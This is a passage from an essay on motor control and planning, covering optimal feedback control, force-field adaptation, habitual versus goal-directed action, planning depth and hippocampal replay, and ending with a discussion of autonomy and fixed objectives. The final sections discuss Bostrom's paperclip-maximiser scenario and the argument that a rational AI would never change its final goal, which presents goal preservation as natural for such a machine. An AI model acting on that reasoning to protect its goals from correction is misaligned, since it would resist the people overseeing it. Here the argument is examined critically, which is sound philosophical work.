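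People can also learn to cope with longer delays. The natural delay in standing balance is about 100 to 160 milliseconds. *Learning to stand with unexpected sensorimotor delays* describes a robot that moves a person's whole body in response to the torque at the ankles, with an adjustable extra delay. When the extra delay was 200 milliseconds or more, people struggled to stay upright and often reached the limits of 6 degrees forward or 3 degrees back. In *Learning to stand with sensorimotor delays generalizes across directions*, 24 people trained with an extra delay of 350 milliseconds. At first they could balance for only a few seconds, but they improved, and what they learned in one direction of sway helped them in the other. A feedback loop with fixed settings couldn't improve like this, but the improvement alone doesn't show whether people learned to predict better or to correct more gently.

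### Correcting only the errors that matter

Todorov and Jordan (2002), in *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination*, proposed that the brain doesn't need to plan a path for the hand before moving it. In their theory, the brain estimates the body's current state from the senses and an internal model, then chooses the command with the lowest expected cost from that moment to the end of the task. In many other models of movement, the brain plans a path first and then uses feedback to keep the hand on it.

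For example, suppose someone has to press with two fingers so that the forces add up to 2 newtons. A controller that aims for 1 newton from each finger will correct both if they drift to 1.1 and 0.9, although the total is still right. An optimal controller would leave them alone. If its cost is

(total − 2)² + r(u₁² + u₂²)

where u₁ and u₂ are the corrections and r is the price of effort, the best correction for each finger is

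u = −(total − 2)/(2 + r)

With r = 0.1, this is 0 when the forces are 1.1 and 0.9, and about −0.095 newtons when both are 1.1.

Todorov and Jordan's companion paper, *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, shows that this holds for a large class of tasks. The optimal correction depends on how steeply the lowest achievable remaining cost rises with the deviation. If the deviation makes no difference to that cost, the controller does not correct it. Correcting it would take effort and could create new errors, because larger commands make muscles noisier.

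If people move this way, their movements should vary most where variation does no harm. Todorov and Jordan tested this with data from eight people who either moved through six targets or traced smooth curves. For each task, they took the difference between the largest and smallest variance along the path and divided it by the average variance. This ratio was 2.10 for the targets and 1.43 for the curves. People were therefore relatively more variable between targets, where the exact path didn't matter.

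For a related experiment with either 5 or 21 targets, Todorov and Jordan simulated controllers that followed people's average path. In the simulations, the faster movements were more variable everywhere, whereas people's extra variability appeared between the targets. This difference is good evidence against a controller that follows a fixed path. The total amount of variability is weaker evidence, because they adjusted the noise in their simulations to roughly match it.

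In *Evidence for the Flexible Sensorimotor Strategies Predicted by Optimal Feedback Control*, Liu and Todorov later asked seven people to reach 30 centimetres to a target that sometimes jumped 5 centimetres to one side. When the jump came late, people corrected for only part of it, and lack of time didn't fully explain why. In the optimal model, a large late correction gives the hand sideways speed that it must lose before it can stop, so people should correct more fully if they don't have to stop. Liu and Todorov tested this in two experiments, in which eight and ten people reached around an obstacle to a target held by a robot. As predicted, people were more accurate when they could hit the target hard than when they had to touch it gently.

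Liu and Todorov predicted the response to a change instead of fitting a cost to movements already recorded. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a recent review, lists models of reaching that minimise sudden changes in the hand's acceleration, changes in the torque at the joints, or the effects of noise. These costs often predict similar movements, which is why tests like Liu and Todorov's are needed.

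Recent work has also compared the strength of people's feedback, or feedback gains, with an optimum. *Spinal Cord Stimulation Improves Deceleration Phase Control during Targeted Reaching Post-Stroke* used a simulated arm to find which gains made a two-second reach smoothest. Like healthy people's gains, the best gains were U-shaped at the elbow and showed the opposite pattern at the shoulder. This match is more informative than a similar hand path because gains describe how the arm responds to errors, but it doesn't show that anything in the brain measures smoothness.

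### Reaching in a force field

*Adaptive Representation of Dynamics during Learning of a Motor Task* (Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi, 1994) reports the best-known experiment on motor adaptation. Eight people held the handle of a robot and made 10-centimetre reaches. The robot applied a force field, pushing the hand with a force that depended on the hand's velocity. For example, a hand moving right at 0.3 metres per second met a force of 3.0 newtons against the movement and 3.4 newtons at right angles to it. The robot applied no force when the hand was still, so people couldn't feel the field before they moved.

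At first the field pushed participants' hands off course, and their paths hooked back to the target at the end of each movement. After 1,000 movements, the paths were nearly straight again. Everyone improved from each set of 250 to the next, and by the end many said they no longer felt the field.

On some reaches, Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi removed the force without warning. People then erred in the opposite direction, and these after-effects grew with practice. Stiffening the arm would not have caused them. Suppose each newton pushes the hand 2 centimetres sideways, so a 3-newton force moves it 6 centimetres. A person could reduce this to 1 centimetre by making the arm six times as stiff, or by anticipating the force and pushing back with 2.5 newtons. When the force disappears, the stiff arm goes straight, but the arm that is pushing back goes 5 centimetres the other way.

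So people had learned to expect the force, which feedback with fixed settings can't explain. After practising on the right, they also showed after-effects on the left, where they had never experienced the field, so they hadn't simply memorised what happened in each place. The after-effects on the left suggested that people had linked the forces to the rotation of their joints rather than to the direction of the hand.

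The form this knowledge takes is less clear. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi described the after-effects as approximately mirror images of the first errors, as expected if people kept the same planned path and added a model of the force. In *What is the nature of motor adaptation to dynamic perturbations?*, Moullet, Roby-Brami and Guigon (2022) tested for this mirror pattern more exactly and found it absent or much weaker than the models predicted. They suggest that people instead learn to aim at a shifted target.

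This would fit Powers's theory, in which a higher loop acts by changing a lower loop's reference value. But the higher loop would have to change that value before the force produced an error, so it would need to have learned something about the force. *The equilibrium point hypothesis revisited* argues that force-field adaptation counts against a related theory, in which the brain moves a limb by shifting the position where the limb's muscle forces balance.

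Optimal control also predicts that the best path through a force field may no longer be straight. In 2008 Jun Izawa and colleagues calculated that when a field pushes the hand sideways, people should follow a slightly curved path that seems to overcompensate for the force. If the force varies unpredictably from reach to reach, the overcompensation should disappear. They observed both tendencies. A controller designed only to restore the original straight path should not produce this curve.

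### Working out which context applies

When someone reaches and doesn't meet the expected force, what they should learn depends on whether the force field has weakened or is only off for now. In 2021 James Heald, Máté Lengyel and Daniel Wolpert published a model called COIN, short for contextual inference, in which the brain keeps a separate memory for each context and estimates which context it is in. *The effects of probabilistic context inference on motor adaptation* gives the example of someone who has learned one context for heavy objects and another for light ones, and uses an object's size and texture to decide how to lift it.

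Suppose a woman remembers a field that needs 3 newtons of compensation and ordinary reaching that needs none. If she gives the field a probability of 80%, she will push with 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 newtons. She then meets no force, which is nine times as likely if the field is off. The probability of the field falls to

0.8 × 1/(0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9) ≈ 0.31

Even if she still remembers the field as needing 3 newtons, she will push with only 0.9 newtons on her next reach. She will seem to have forgotten most of what she learned, but the main change is in her estimate of which context she is in. The model also updates every memory after each reach, in proportion to the probability of its context, so her memory of the field weakens somewhat too.

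This helps to explain why people often adapt faster the second time they meet a force, an effect called savings. It also explains spontaneous recovery. If people learn one field and then briefly practise with the opposite one, their compensation for the first can return once they stop getting feedback about their errors. *Structuring the World*, a recent review, emphasises that people rarely have direct information about when a context has changed, so they have to infer it.

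Simpler models can explain some of this. Suppose that after training in the opposite field, a fast learning process pushes left by 1 newton while a slow one still pushes right by 1. The two cancel, but if the fast process decays sooner, the push to the right returns. *Contextual effects in sensorimotor adaptation adhere to associative learning rules* explains the influence of cues with a standard rule from conditioning research, though the simple version of that rule doesn't account for spontaneous recovery or savings.

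*Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework* offers a recent alternative to COIN from control theory. Like COIN, its model updates several processes at once and allows learning that doesn't immediately affect behaviour, but it doesn't use the same probability calculations. COIN also needs assumptions that can be hard to check. For example, *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* simulated a one-minute break in COIN as 15 reaches without feedback.

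Whichever model is right, the size of an error isn't enough to predict how someone will adapt. The same error can cause a large or small change depending on what it indicates about the situation, and a control description that includes only the error and the gain leaves this out. Information processing is therefore a useful description of motor adaptation, even though the task is one of control.

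### Muscles that keep their habits

If the brain calculates the best muscle commands, it should change them when a muscle changes. Suppose two equally strong muscles pull in the same direction and must produce 10 newtons together. If effort is the sum of their squared activities, the best solution is 5 units of activity from each. If one muscle loses half its strength, the best solution is 4 units from the weak muscle and 8 from the other, for a total effort of 80. Someone who kept activating both equally would need about 6.7 units from each, for a total effort of 89. If the weak muscle stopped working altogether, the best solution would take an effort of 100, while activating both equally would take 200.

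In *Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal*, De Rugy, Loeb and Carroll tested how people respond to changes like these. Fifteen volunteers, including two of the researchers, moved a cursor to 16 targets by pushing with the wrist. In most of the experiments, a computer estimated the force from the electrical activity of five muscles, so the researchers could change a muscle's effect on the cursor without injuring anyone.

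For six people, the computer ignored one muscle. They made it nearly three times as active instead of relaxing it, and it was still that active after 768 reaches over about an hour and a half. They had learned to hit the targets by pushing harder and in different directions, but they still used their usual muscle pattern for each push. For another six people, the computer made the effect of one muscle very noisy. Their cursors became much less steady, but they used the noisy muscle as much as before.

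People might have ignored these changes because their wrists felt normal. De Rugy and colleagues therefore temporarily damaged a real muscle by stretching it while they stimulated it electrically, which reduced its force without affecting its sense organs. An optimal model predicted that the damaged muscle's activity would rise by 17%, because the wrist's muscles pull in different directions and can't fully replace one another. It rose by 80%. Scaling up the old muscle pattern explained 87% of the variation in activity, whereas the optimal model explained 6%.

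To test whether people could produce the better patterns, the researchers asked five people to push with the palm facing down while the computer treated their muscles as if the palm faced up. All five could produce the right patterns with the palm up, but in the test their muscle activity stayed closer to the usual palm-down pattern.

Defenders of optimal control could reply that people needed more practice. De Rugy and colleagues accept that the experiments covered only the first few hours, but point out that this was long enough for people to learn to hit the targets. Defenders could also argue, as Todorov and Jordan did in 2002, that adapted behaviour is optimal for the changes the nervous system believes have happened, which may not be the changes the experimenter made. This argument is reasonable when the change is artificial, but less convincing when a real muscle has become weaker.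 It also makes the theory very hard to refute unless researchers can independently establish what the nervous system "believes".

The experiments are therefore strong evidence that the brain doesn't recalculate the best command for every muscle as conditions change. But they don't show that the habits were poor to begin with. Years of practice could have produced patterns that work well in a normal wrist, and the brain could then recall them instead of calculating new ones.

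### When the task keeps changing

People sometimes fail to adjust their movements even when they know how. Orban de Xivry (2013), in *Trial-to-Trial Reoptimization of Motor Behavior Due to Changes in Task Demands*, asked 51 people in four experiments to reach for targets either 0.5 or 8 centimetres wide. On some reaches, a robot guided the hand along a straight line that ended 2 centimetres to one side of the target's centre and measured how hard people pushed back. Optimal feedback control predicts that people should push back harder when the target is narrow, because a 2-centimetre error would miss the narrow target but still hit the wide one.

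They did so when the target stayed the same width for many reaches in a row. When the width varied at random, the difference was much smaller in the first experiment and not statistically significant in the next two. More practice didn't help, and neither did showing people the width about a second in advance. But when a long run of one width ended, people had adjusted to the new width by the time the robot next tested them, five reaches later.

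So people could produce both responses, but they didn't switch freely between them. Orban de Xivry suggests that switching may carry a penalty. If so, keeping a compromise response might be optimal, but researchers would have to measure the penalty separately. Otherwise, they could use it to explain any failure to adjust. The result may also depend on the experiment's unusual display, which hid the hand's sideways position during the reach. Earlier studies had found that people could adjust their feedback from one reach to the next.

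### Best or good enough?

In the late 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that adapted without looking for the best solution. It had four linked units, each with a pivoting magnet that had to stay near the middle of its range. If a magnet moved too far, a switch changed that unit's settings to one of 25 combinations chosen in advance at random. The machine kept switching until all four magnets stayed within range. Ashby thought of the magnets as essential variables, like body temperature, which an animal must keep within limits to survive. Rorot (2022), in *Counting with Cilia*, notes that such a machine could recover even if someone reversed the effect of its actions.

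A boat could adapt in the same way. If someone wired its motor backwards so that its gain became −0.6, a boat 1 metre from the buoy would be 1.6 metres away after one step and 6.6 after four. A switch could choose a new gain at random whenever the boat left a 5-metre range. A gain of 1.5 would almost always keep the boat in range, so the switch would leave it unchanged. But with equal weights on distance and effort, the penalty per step is 4.33 at this gain, compared with 1.62 at the best gain. The homeostat would therefore stop at a gain that an optimiser would keep improving.

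Powers proposed a similar process called reorganisation. When variables such as body temperature or nutrition stay away from their inherited reference values, the brain's control loops change at random, and faster when the error is larger. In later versions of the theory, a change continues in the same direction while the error falls and takes a new random direction when the error rises. Powers compared this to the way bacteria find food. This version tends to reduce the error, so it is a slow kind of optimisation, even though nothing calculates the best direction. The distinction between "good enough" and "best" depends on whether the changes stop at an acceptable range or continue as long as any improvement is possible.

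Neither form of random search explains force-field adaptation well. The homeostat's four switches had 390,625 possible combinations, and a machine that tries them at random doesn't get steadily closer to one that works. People in the force field improved steadily, and they seem to have learned from their errors which way to change. The wrist-muscle results fit "good enough" better, since most people could hit the targets with their old muscle patterns and had little reason to change them.

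Recent research on risky movements also found that people can settle on a suboptimal strategy. *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk* had people aim at a bar with a reward on one half and a penalty on the other. Feedback about whether they had won or lost helped them more than feedback about where they had landed. About a quarter of those who saw where they landed after each attempt still put too much weight on avoiding losses.

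The "good enough" account has the same weakness as an unspecified cost function, because a researcher who chooses the acceptable range after seeing the results can make almost any behaviour fit. The account is also hard to reconcile with de Rugy's noisy-muscle experiment. The noise made people worse at the task, so a homeostat with a strict enough limit on errors would have changed its settings, but people kept using the muscle as before.

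## What planning shows

De Rugy's volunteers kept using a noisy wrist muscle out of habit, although it made their aim worse. Planning means choosing an action by working out its consequences, so a planner should change its action as soon as the consequences change. But planners are hard to recognise just by watching, because a rat that presses a lever out of habit looks the same as one that presses because it expects food.

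In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson separated the two with a method now called outcome devaluation. Hungry rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind whatever they did. Then, with the lever out of reach, the psychologists made some rats ill after eating the earned food and others ill after eating the free food. When the lever returned, pressing it produced nothing. Rats that had become averse to the earned food pressed less than the others.

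The test depends on the food tray being empty. An animal that had only stored a value for pressing, built up through reward prediction errors, would have no reason to lower that value, because it hadn't pressed the lever since the illness. Unrewarded presses would lower it, but equally in both groups. The rats must therefore have combined two facts learned at different times, that pressing brought this food and that this food was now bad.

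Adams later found that long training removes the effect. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the food had made them ill, but rats that had earned 500 pressed as much as before. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, many later experiments replicated this.

The evidence for the same change in people is mixed. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* counts several human experiments among the replications, but de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts to produce habits through longer training. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that a weak devaluation procedure can make planned actions look like habits, because someone who still somewhat likes the food has a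 reason to keep working for it.

Devaluation also doesn't distinguish planning from simpler kinds of control. If a rat controls the rate at which it gets food, as Yin proposed, illness might lower the reference value for that food to zero. The rat would then have no error to correct and would stop pressing, even if it never predicted the result of the next press. A better test of planning would make the right choice depend on where each action is likely to lead.

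### Winning by an unlikely route

Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published such a test, the two-step task, in 2011. In each round, a person first chooses between two options, left and right. Left leads to room A 70% of the time and to room B 30% of the time, and right does the reverse. In each room the person chooses again and may win a reward. The chances of winning change gradually, so people have to keep learning.

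*Active inference and the two-step task* explains why the unlikely transitions matter. Suppose a woman chooses left, lands in room B against the odds, and wins. To keep the sums simple, let each room have a single value, let every value start at 0.5, and let the learning rate be 0.2. A habit learner raises the value of going left to 0.6 and goes left again. A planner raises the value of room B to 0.6 and works out where each choice is likely to lead:

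left: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

right: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The planner therefore switches to right, although left has just paid.

Daw and colleagues found that people behaved partly like a habit learner and partly like a planner. They tended to repeat a first choice that had led to a reward, as a habit learner would, but this tendency was weaker after an unlikely transition, as a planner's would be. Signals in the striatum also reflected both kinds of value. Many researchers concluded that two systems run side by side, and they call the habit learner model-free and the planner model-based.

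However, a planner who misunderstands the task can produce the same mixture. If the woman thinks that the routes have changed and that left now usually leads to room B, planning will make her go left again. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, tried to prevent such misunderstandings by explaining the unlikely transitions with a story about a magic carpet or a spaceship. The full study, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, found that people with better instructions mostly planned and showed little or no simple habit learning, and that many participants had misunderstood the task in important ways.

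A habit learner can also be mistaken for a planner. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018), the same researchers showed that small changes to the task's design can make a pure habit learner produce the pattern that usually identifies a planner. The original mixture is therefore weak evidence for two systems.

We can't conclude that people nearly always plan. When Castro Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) gave people a version of the task without explaining its structure, they behaved like habit learners at first, and only a minority began to plan with experience. Planning increased sharply once they heard how the task worked. People may also have lacked a reason to plan, because planning earned little extra in the original version, as *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*,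 conclude that people adjust how much they plan to the demands of their surroundings.

### Looking several moves ahead

Consider a game of two moves in which each move wins or loses points. Going left wins 5 points and leads to a choice between losing 10 and losing 5. Going right loses 5 points and leads to a choice between winning 10 and losing 10. The possible totals are

left: 5 − 10 = −5, or 5 − 5 = 0

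right: −5 + 10 = 5, or −5 − 10 = −15

Someone who looks one move ahead goes left and ends with 0 at best, while someone who looks two moves ahead accepts the loss on the right and ends with 5.

This search has only four routes. With two options at every move, looking ten moves ahead would mean searching 1,024 routes, and most games offer many more options. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The first five moves can be played in 36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32 ways, or about 45 million. Checking a thousand of these every second would take more than 12 hours.

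One model of a human player saves time by giving each position a quick score, based on features such as three pieces in a row. It then looks further along whichever line of play seems best so far and discards moves that score badly. It overlooks some features at random, as an inattentive person might.

After van Opheusden and colleagues fitted this model to part of each person's play, it predicted about 41% of that person's other moves, far more than random guessing would. Observers who knew the game correctly told the model's moves from a human's only 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The eye movements of ten players are better evidence that people plan as the model does, because a model can imitate choices without sharing the process behind them. The squares these players looked at while thinking tended to be the ones the model visited in its search, with an average correlation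 of 0.54.

Thirty people then played over five sessions. Their ratings on the Elo scale, which is used to compare chess players, rose by 90 points on average. A player with that advantage should score about 63% against an opponent at the old level. According to the model, deeper search accounted for 36 of the points and fewer oversights for 46. People's scoring of positions didn't improve. They also played faster in later sessions, so they weren't searching deeper by taking longer. Among 1,000 people who played on their phones, search depth increased in the same way, but their scoring of positions improved too.

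The estimated change in depth is more reliable than the estimates of depth. The model fitted people's play best when it searched four to six moves ahead, further than players said they looked. But it often kept searching after its choice had stopped changing, and the estimates fell when van Opheusden and colleagues added a rule for stopping early. In another experiment, people searched deeper with 20 seconds per move than with 5, but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more.

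Psychologists have long debated whether experts search further or just recognise more patterns. In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) say that a study by van Opheusden and colleagues contributes to this important debate, but its results don't require choosing between the two explanations. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that experts remembered the game's important features better than novices did, and suggest that seeing these features quickly leaves time to search further. Beginners may hardly search at all. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) finds that people judge an unfamiliar game by imagining quick, shallow play.

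Planning of this kind is the best case for describing the brain as an information processor. A player can't perceive a position four moves away, because it isn't on the board yet. If she only reduced the error she could currently see, she would go left in the two-move game. To explain the choice of a player who plans ahead, we have to say which positions she considered, how she scored them and how she combined the scores. But we can't tell from this description how much searching is enough.

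### When to stop thinking

If thinking takes time, it can be better to plan less far ahead. Suppose a player has found a route worth 5 points and could check one more. The known part of the new route adds up to 0, and its last move is equally likely to be worth −10, −5, 5 or 10. Only a 10 would beat her first route, by 5 points, so checking gains her a quarter of 5, or 1.25 points, on average. She should check if the time and effort are equivalent to losing 1 point, and stop if they are equivalent to losing 2.

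In 2022 Frederick Callaway and colleagues extended this reasoning to whole plans. They calculated which possibility a person should consider next, and when to stop, to get the highest expected reward after subtracting a fixed amount for each possibility considered. To make people's thinking visible, they hid rewards and penalties along the paths of a web on a screen. People could reveal each one by clicking on it and waiting three seconds before choosing a route.

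The 95 people in the first experiment earned about 0.9 points less per round than the best strategy would have earned with the same number of clicks, and about 4.9 more than random clicking would have. They usually explored the path that looked best so far. In a second experiment, people whose webs had the largest rewards and penalties at the start of each path tended to compare the starts of several paths, while people whose webs had them at the end tended to follow one path to its end, as the theory predicted.

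This is a fairer test of optimisation than fitting a cost to a single pattern of behaviour. Callaway and colleagues fitted the cost of thinking to each person, so they had some of the freedom that the biologist had in explaining the boat's gain. But they also tested whether the theory could predict how people's strategies would change when the rewards moved, which a wrong theory could have failed to do.

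People weren't perfect planners, though. When they could click anywhere, they mostly worked forwards from the start, even where other orders were just as good. The task was also easier than most planning, because the values they revealed stayed on the screen. And they can't have been calculating the best strategy directly, because deciding which of the puzzle's 16 hidden values to reveal was a problem with more than four billion possible states. Optimisation therefore provides a standard that people come close to, but how they do it is still unknown.

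Other research supports the idea that people avoid unnecessary thinking. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* found that people's first plans usually looked as far ahead as each problem required, which ranged from one to eight steps. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* found that players think for longer in positions where more thought is likely to improve the move.

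People can also make a search smaller by dividing it up. A journey of ten steps with two options at each has 1,024 possible routes. If a traveller first decides to pass through a landmark halfway, she can plan two journeys of five steps, each with at most 32 routes. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* reports that people's choices of subgoals, such as the landmark, are consistent with reducing planning effort in this way. Planning through a landmark can mean missing the shortest route, but finding that route might have taken more effort than it saved.

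### Does the hippocampus rehearse routes?

The hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is in a particular place. When a rat stops moving, its place cells often fire in rapid sequence, as if the rat were running along a path. Researchers call this replay, and some think it is the animal's search for a route.

*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) describes an artificial network that could either move through a maze or pause to imagine up to eight moves. Each real move took 400 milliseconds of a 20-second round and each imagined sequence took 120, so imagining a sequence was worthwhile if it saved more than about a third of a move on average. The researchers trained the network to collect as many rewards as possible, without telling it when to pause. It learned to pause mainly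 at the start of a route and far from the goal. When they made it pause equally often but at random times, it collected fewer rewards.

The 94 people who navigated the same mazes also thought longest at the start of a route and far from the goal. But the match in individual situations was weak. The network's tendency to pause had a correlation of 0.19 with people's thinking time, while distance to the goal alone had a correlation of 0.27. After Jensen and colleagues allowed for distance, the network's correlation fell to 0.07, which is more than chance would produce but explains very little of why people paused when they did.

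Jensen and colleagues also reanalysed recordings from rats that had to keep returning to a home location in a maze whose walls moved between sessions. The rats' replays mostly avoided the new walls and passed through home more often than expected by chance. When a replay reached home, the rat was more likely to set off in the direction the replay had taken. When rats replayed several paths in a row before setting off, the later replays were more likely to reach home, as if each had improved the plan.

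None of this establishes that replay guides the rat. A rat that already intends to go left might replay the left path because of that intention. The improvement over several replays could also arise because rats tend to stop replaying once a path reaches home, which would mean that any long series contains early failures. *Hippocampal CA1 neuronal ensembles efficiently discriminate routes during foraging- and homing-like task*, from November 2026, reports that hippocampal activity in waiting mice predicted which route they would take, but a decision the mouse had already made could explain that just as well as a search still in progress could.

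Some evidence counts against the idea that replay is used for planning. *The hippocampus as a generative model*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which replay was unrelated to the animal's next choice and instead favoured places that had once held rewards or that the animal hadn't visited recently. This would make sense if replay protects old memories. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* reproduces many known features of replay with a model of memory in which replay doesn't serve to improve choices.

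Replay may support planning at some times and memory preservation at others. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that people replayed possible future paths more before a choice when planning was more useful. After learning the result, they replayed paths they had visited less often in the recent past. Animals may also look ahead without stopping. *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* describes rapid sweeps of activity that point towards the goal while a rat is moving, and suggests that these sweeps may shape later replays. To show that any such activity is a search, experimenters would need to change the path it represents and see whether the animal changes its route.

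### Running a control loop on imagination

Someone following a chosen route can step around a puddle without making a new plan, because feedback corrects her course towards the next landmark, but she may have to search for another route if a road is closed. Planning also continues during movement. *The Planning Horizon for Movement Sequences* found that people prepare about three or four movements ahead while carrying out a sequence. Each movement they finish frees some capacity to prepare a later one. The control description fits this part of planning well, since a plan can supply the reference values and feedback can correct for whatever the plan doesn't cover.

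Powers wanted control to explain the choice of plan as well. *Living in the Loop* (Mansell, de Hullu and colleagues, 2023) sets out his eleven levels of control. The ninth handles programs, including plans that "branch out in imagination". Normally, a higher loop sends a reference value to a lower one. In imagination, that value returns to the higher loop as if it were the sensed result, so a person can experience having turned left without moving.

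A signal that returned unchanged would make every plan succeed. The woman could imagine walking along a closed road as easily as an open one. Later perceptual control theorists therefore added a model of the world between the imagined action and the imagined result. No general theorem requires a controller to contain a model that predicts the effects of its actions, but a planner needs one. With this addition, the theory can explain planning, but it now includes much the same search as the information-processing description.

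The evidence for this account is indirect. *Online corrections can occur within movement imagery* reports that people can correct an imagined movement while it is under way, as they might if a feedback loop were running on imagined input. Bach, Frank and Kunde (2022), in *Why motor imagery is not really motoric*, argue that people plan actions in terms of the effects they want to perceive, which is close to Powers's view that behaviour controls perception. Both ideas are compatible with an internal model that predicts the results of commands. Neither paper tests a control model as precisely as the tracking experiments did. Mansell and colleagues present the eleven levels as a hypothesis to be tested.

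The theory could be tested by looking at when people stop planning. Suppose the player in the two-move game has a reference value of 5 points. She imagines going left, finds at best 0, and still has an error. She then imagines going right and winning 10, which removes the error, so she stops. A loop like this should stop at the first plan that reaches its reference value, however close the alternatives are. In Callaway's first experiment, people were indeed more likely to stop when their best path was worth more, but its lead over the next best path had a larger effect. This counts against the simplest version of the loop. A defender could reply that people were controlling how sure they felt about their choice, but would then need to specify, before seeing when people stopped, how sure they wanted to be.

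## Whether autonomy requires goals that no fixed target dictates

People in the planning experiments chose their own moves, but the experimenters decided what earned points. An agent is autonomous in the weak sense if it pursues a given goal without help, which is what engineers usually mean when they call a self-driving car autonomous. In the strong sense, an autonomous agent also sets the goal, as someone does when she decides to devote her life to knowledge or justice. *Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020) connects this strong sense with Kant, who described autonomy as giving oneself the law.

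The strong sense leads to an argument about fixed optimisation targets, which are objective functions that an agent can't change:

1. An autonomous agent sets its own goals.
2. An agent bound to a fixed optimisation target neither set that target nor can change it.
3. Such an agent adopts every other goal only because it serves the target.
4. An agent whose goals all serve a target that it neither set nor can change does not set its own goals.
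5. Therefore, an agent bound to a fixed optimisation target is not autonomous.

If strong autonomy requires goals that no fixed target dictates, and people are autonomous in this sense, then no fixed target governs them. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to deny either that strong autonomy requires such goals or that people have it. Whether the argument succeeds depends largely on what makes a goal an agent's own.

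### What makes a goal one's own?

For Yin, the chief difference between an organism and a man-made control system is where the reference values come from. A user sets a thermostat's dial, so the preference for 20 degrees is the user's. Nobody can set an animal's reference values directly. An experimenter can only influence them, by depriving the animal of something it needs or by interfering with its nervous system. Yin suspects that man-made systems misled Wiener into placing the comparison with the reference value outside the organism.

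An animal's reference values come from a chain of higher loops, which has to end somewhere. Yin ends it with Ashby's essential variables, such as blood pressure, whose reference value is the built-in firing rate of certain neurons in the brainstem. The animal never chose that rate. Yin's account therefore explains how a goal can belong to an animal, but an animal could have its own goals in this sense and still be bound to a fixed target.

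Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, base goals on self-maintenance. A habit guides behaviour, and that behaviour strengthens the habit. They think a single habit is more like a parasite than an agent, but a web of habits that depend on one another can thrive or fall apart. In their view, the ultimate goal of behaviour is to maintain this web, and other goals serve that one.

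Barandiaran and Rama give the example of a party guest who identifies with drinking ginger ale from a particular kind of glass. There is no ginger ale in the fridge or the pantry, and the nearest shop has run out of the right brand, so the guest tries a café. If every source failed, the guest would have to give up the ginger ale and find another way to feel at ease among friends. Barandiaran and Rama call behaviour goal-directed only if the agent responds to failure in this way. If a goal were just whatever state an agent tends towards, no agent could fail, and the goal of every living thing would be to die.

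The requirements of self-maintenance change with a person's habits, so it is not a fixed target. A politician who becomes a full-time parent has a different way of life to maintain. But a goal this flexible rules out very little, since almost anything a person does for long will maintain some habit.

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, distinguish organisms, which generate the constraints that guide them, from artificial systems, which satisfy objectives that someone else specifies. They count a bacterium as a minimal agent because it regulates itself in ways that sustain its own metabolism. To show that the bacterium isn't just following a fixed objective, researchers would have to change its surroundings and find that it reorganises itself in ways no fixed description captures.

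One of their examples is the bacterium *E. coli*, which turns down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, in anticipation of a lack of oxygen. When experimenters reversed the relationship between temperature and oxygen, the bacteria evolved a weaker response. This is good evidence that the response can change. But the change took place in a lineage over generations, and both the old and new responses helped the bacteria survive, so it doesn't show that any bacterium changed its goal.

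*Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (Soto and Sonnenschein, 2025) also appeals to origins, arguing that machines' apparent agency reflects the agency of the people who made them. But no animal designed its own nervous system. Evolution supplied a baby's need for food, just as a factory supplied the thermostat's dial. The difference is that the dial serves a user's purposes, whereas evolution has no purposes for the baby's hunger to serve, so the hunger is the baby's own in Yin's sense even though the baby didn't set it.

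### Can a rational agent change its final goal?

Totschnig accepts that an agent with an unchangeable goal lacks strong autonomy, but he denies that an intelligent agent must have such a goal. He is replying to writers on the future of artificial intelligence, including Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who make what he calls the finality argument. According to this argument, a rational agent judges every action by its final goal. Changing that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it, so the agent will never choose to change it. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paper clips turns the whole universe into paper clips.

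People do seem to change their final goals, as when an activist leaves politics to devote herself to her family. Defenders of the finality argument reply that she never had a final goal, because evolution and society gave her competing motives. Totschnig thinks this explains some cases but not all. The disagreement matters less for the question of the brain than it seems to, because both sides accept that many people have no fixed final goal and disagree about whether this is a strength or a defect.

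Totschnig's first objection to the finality argument is that an agent's understanding of its goal depends on its understanding of the world. A machine built to make paper clips would have to decide whether a bent wire still counts as a paper clip when there is no paper left. More technical wording wouldn't settle every such question. Scientists define the metre in terms of light, a vacuum and the second, and any of those ideas could change. Someone given an old instruction to collect phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released, would have to reinterpret the instruction or give up.

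So no wording of a goal can determine everything an agent will do. But an agent can reinterpret a goal without choosing a new one. Someone who wants to eat healthily will change what she eats if she learns that her diet is bad for her, but she will still want to eat healthily.

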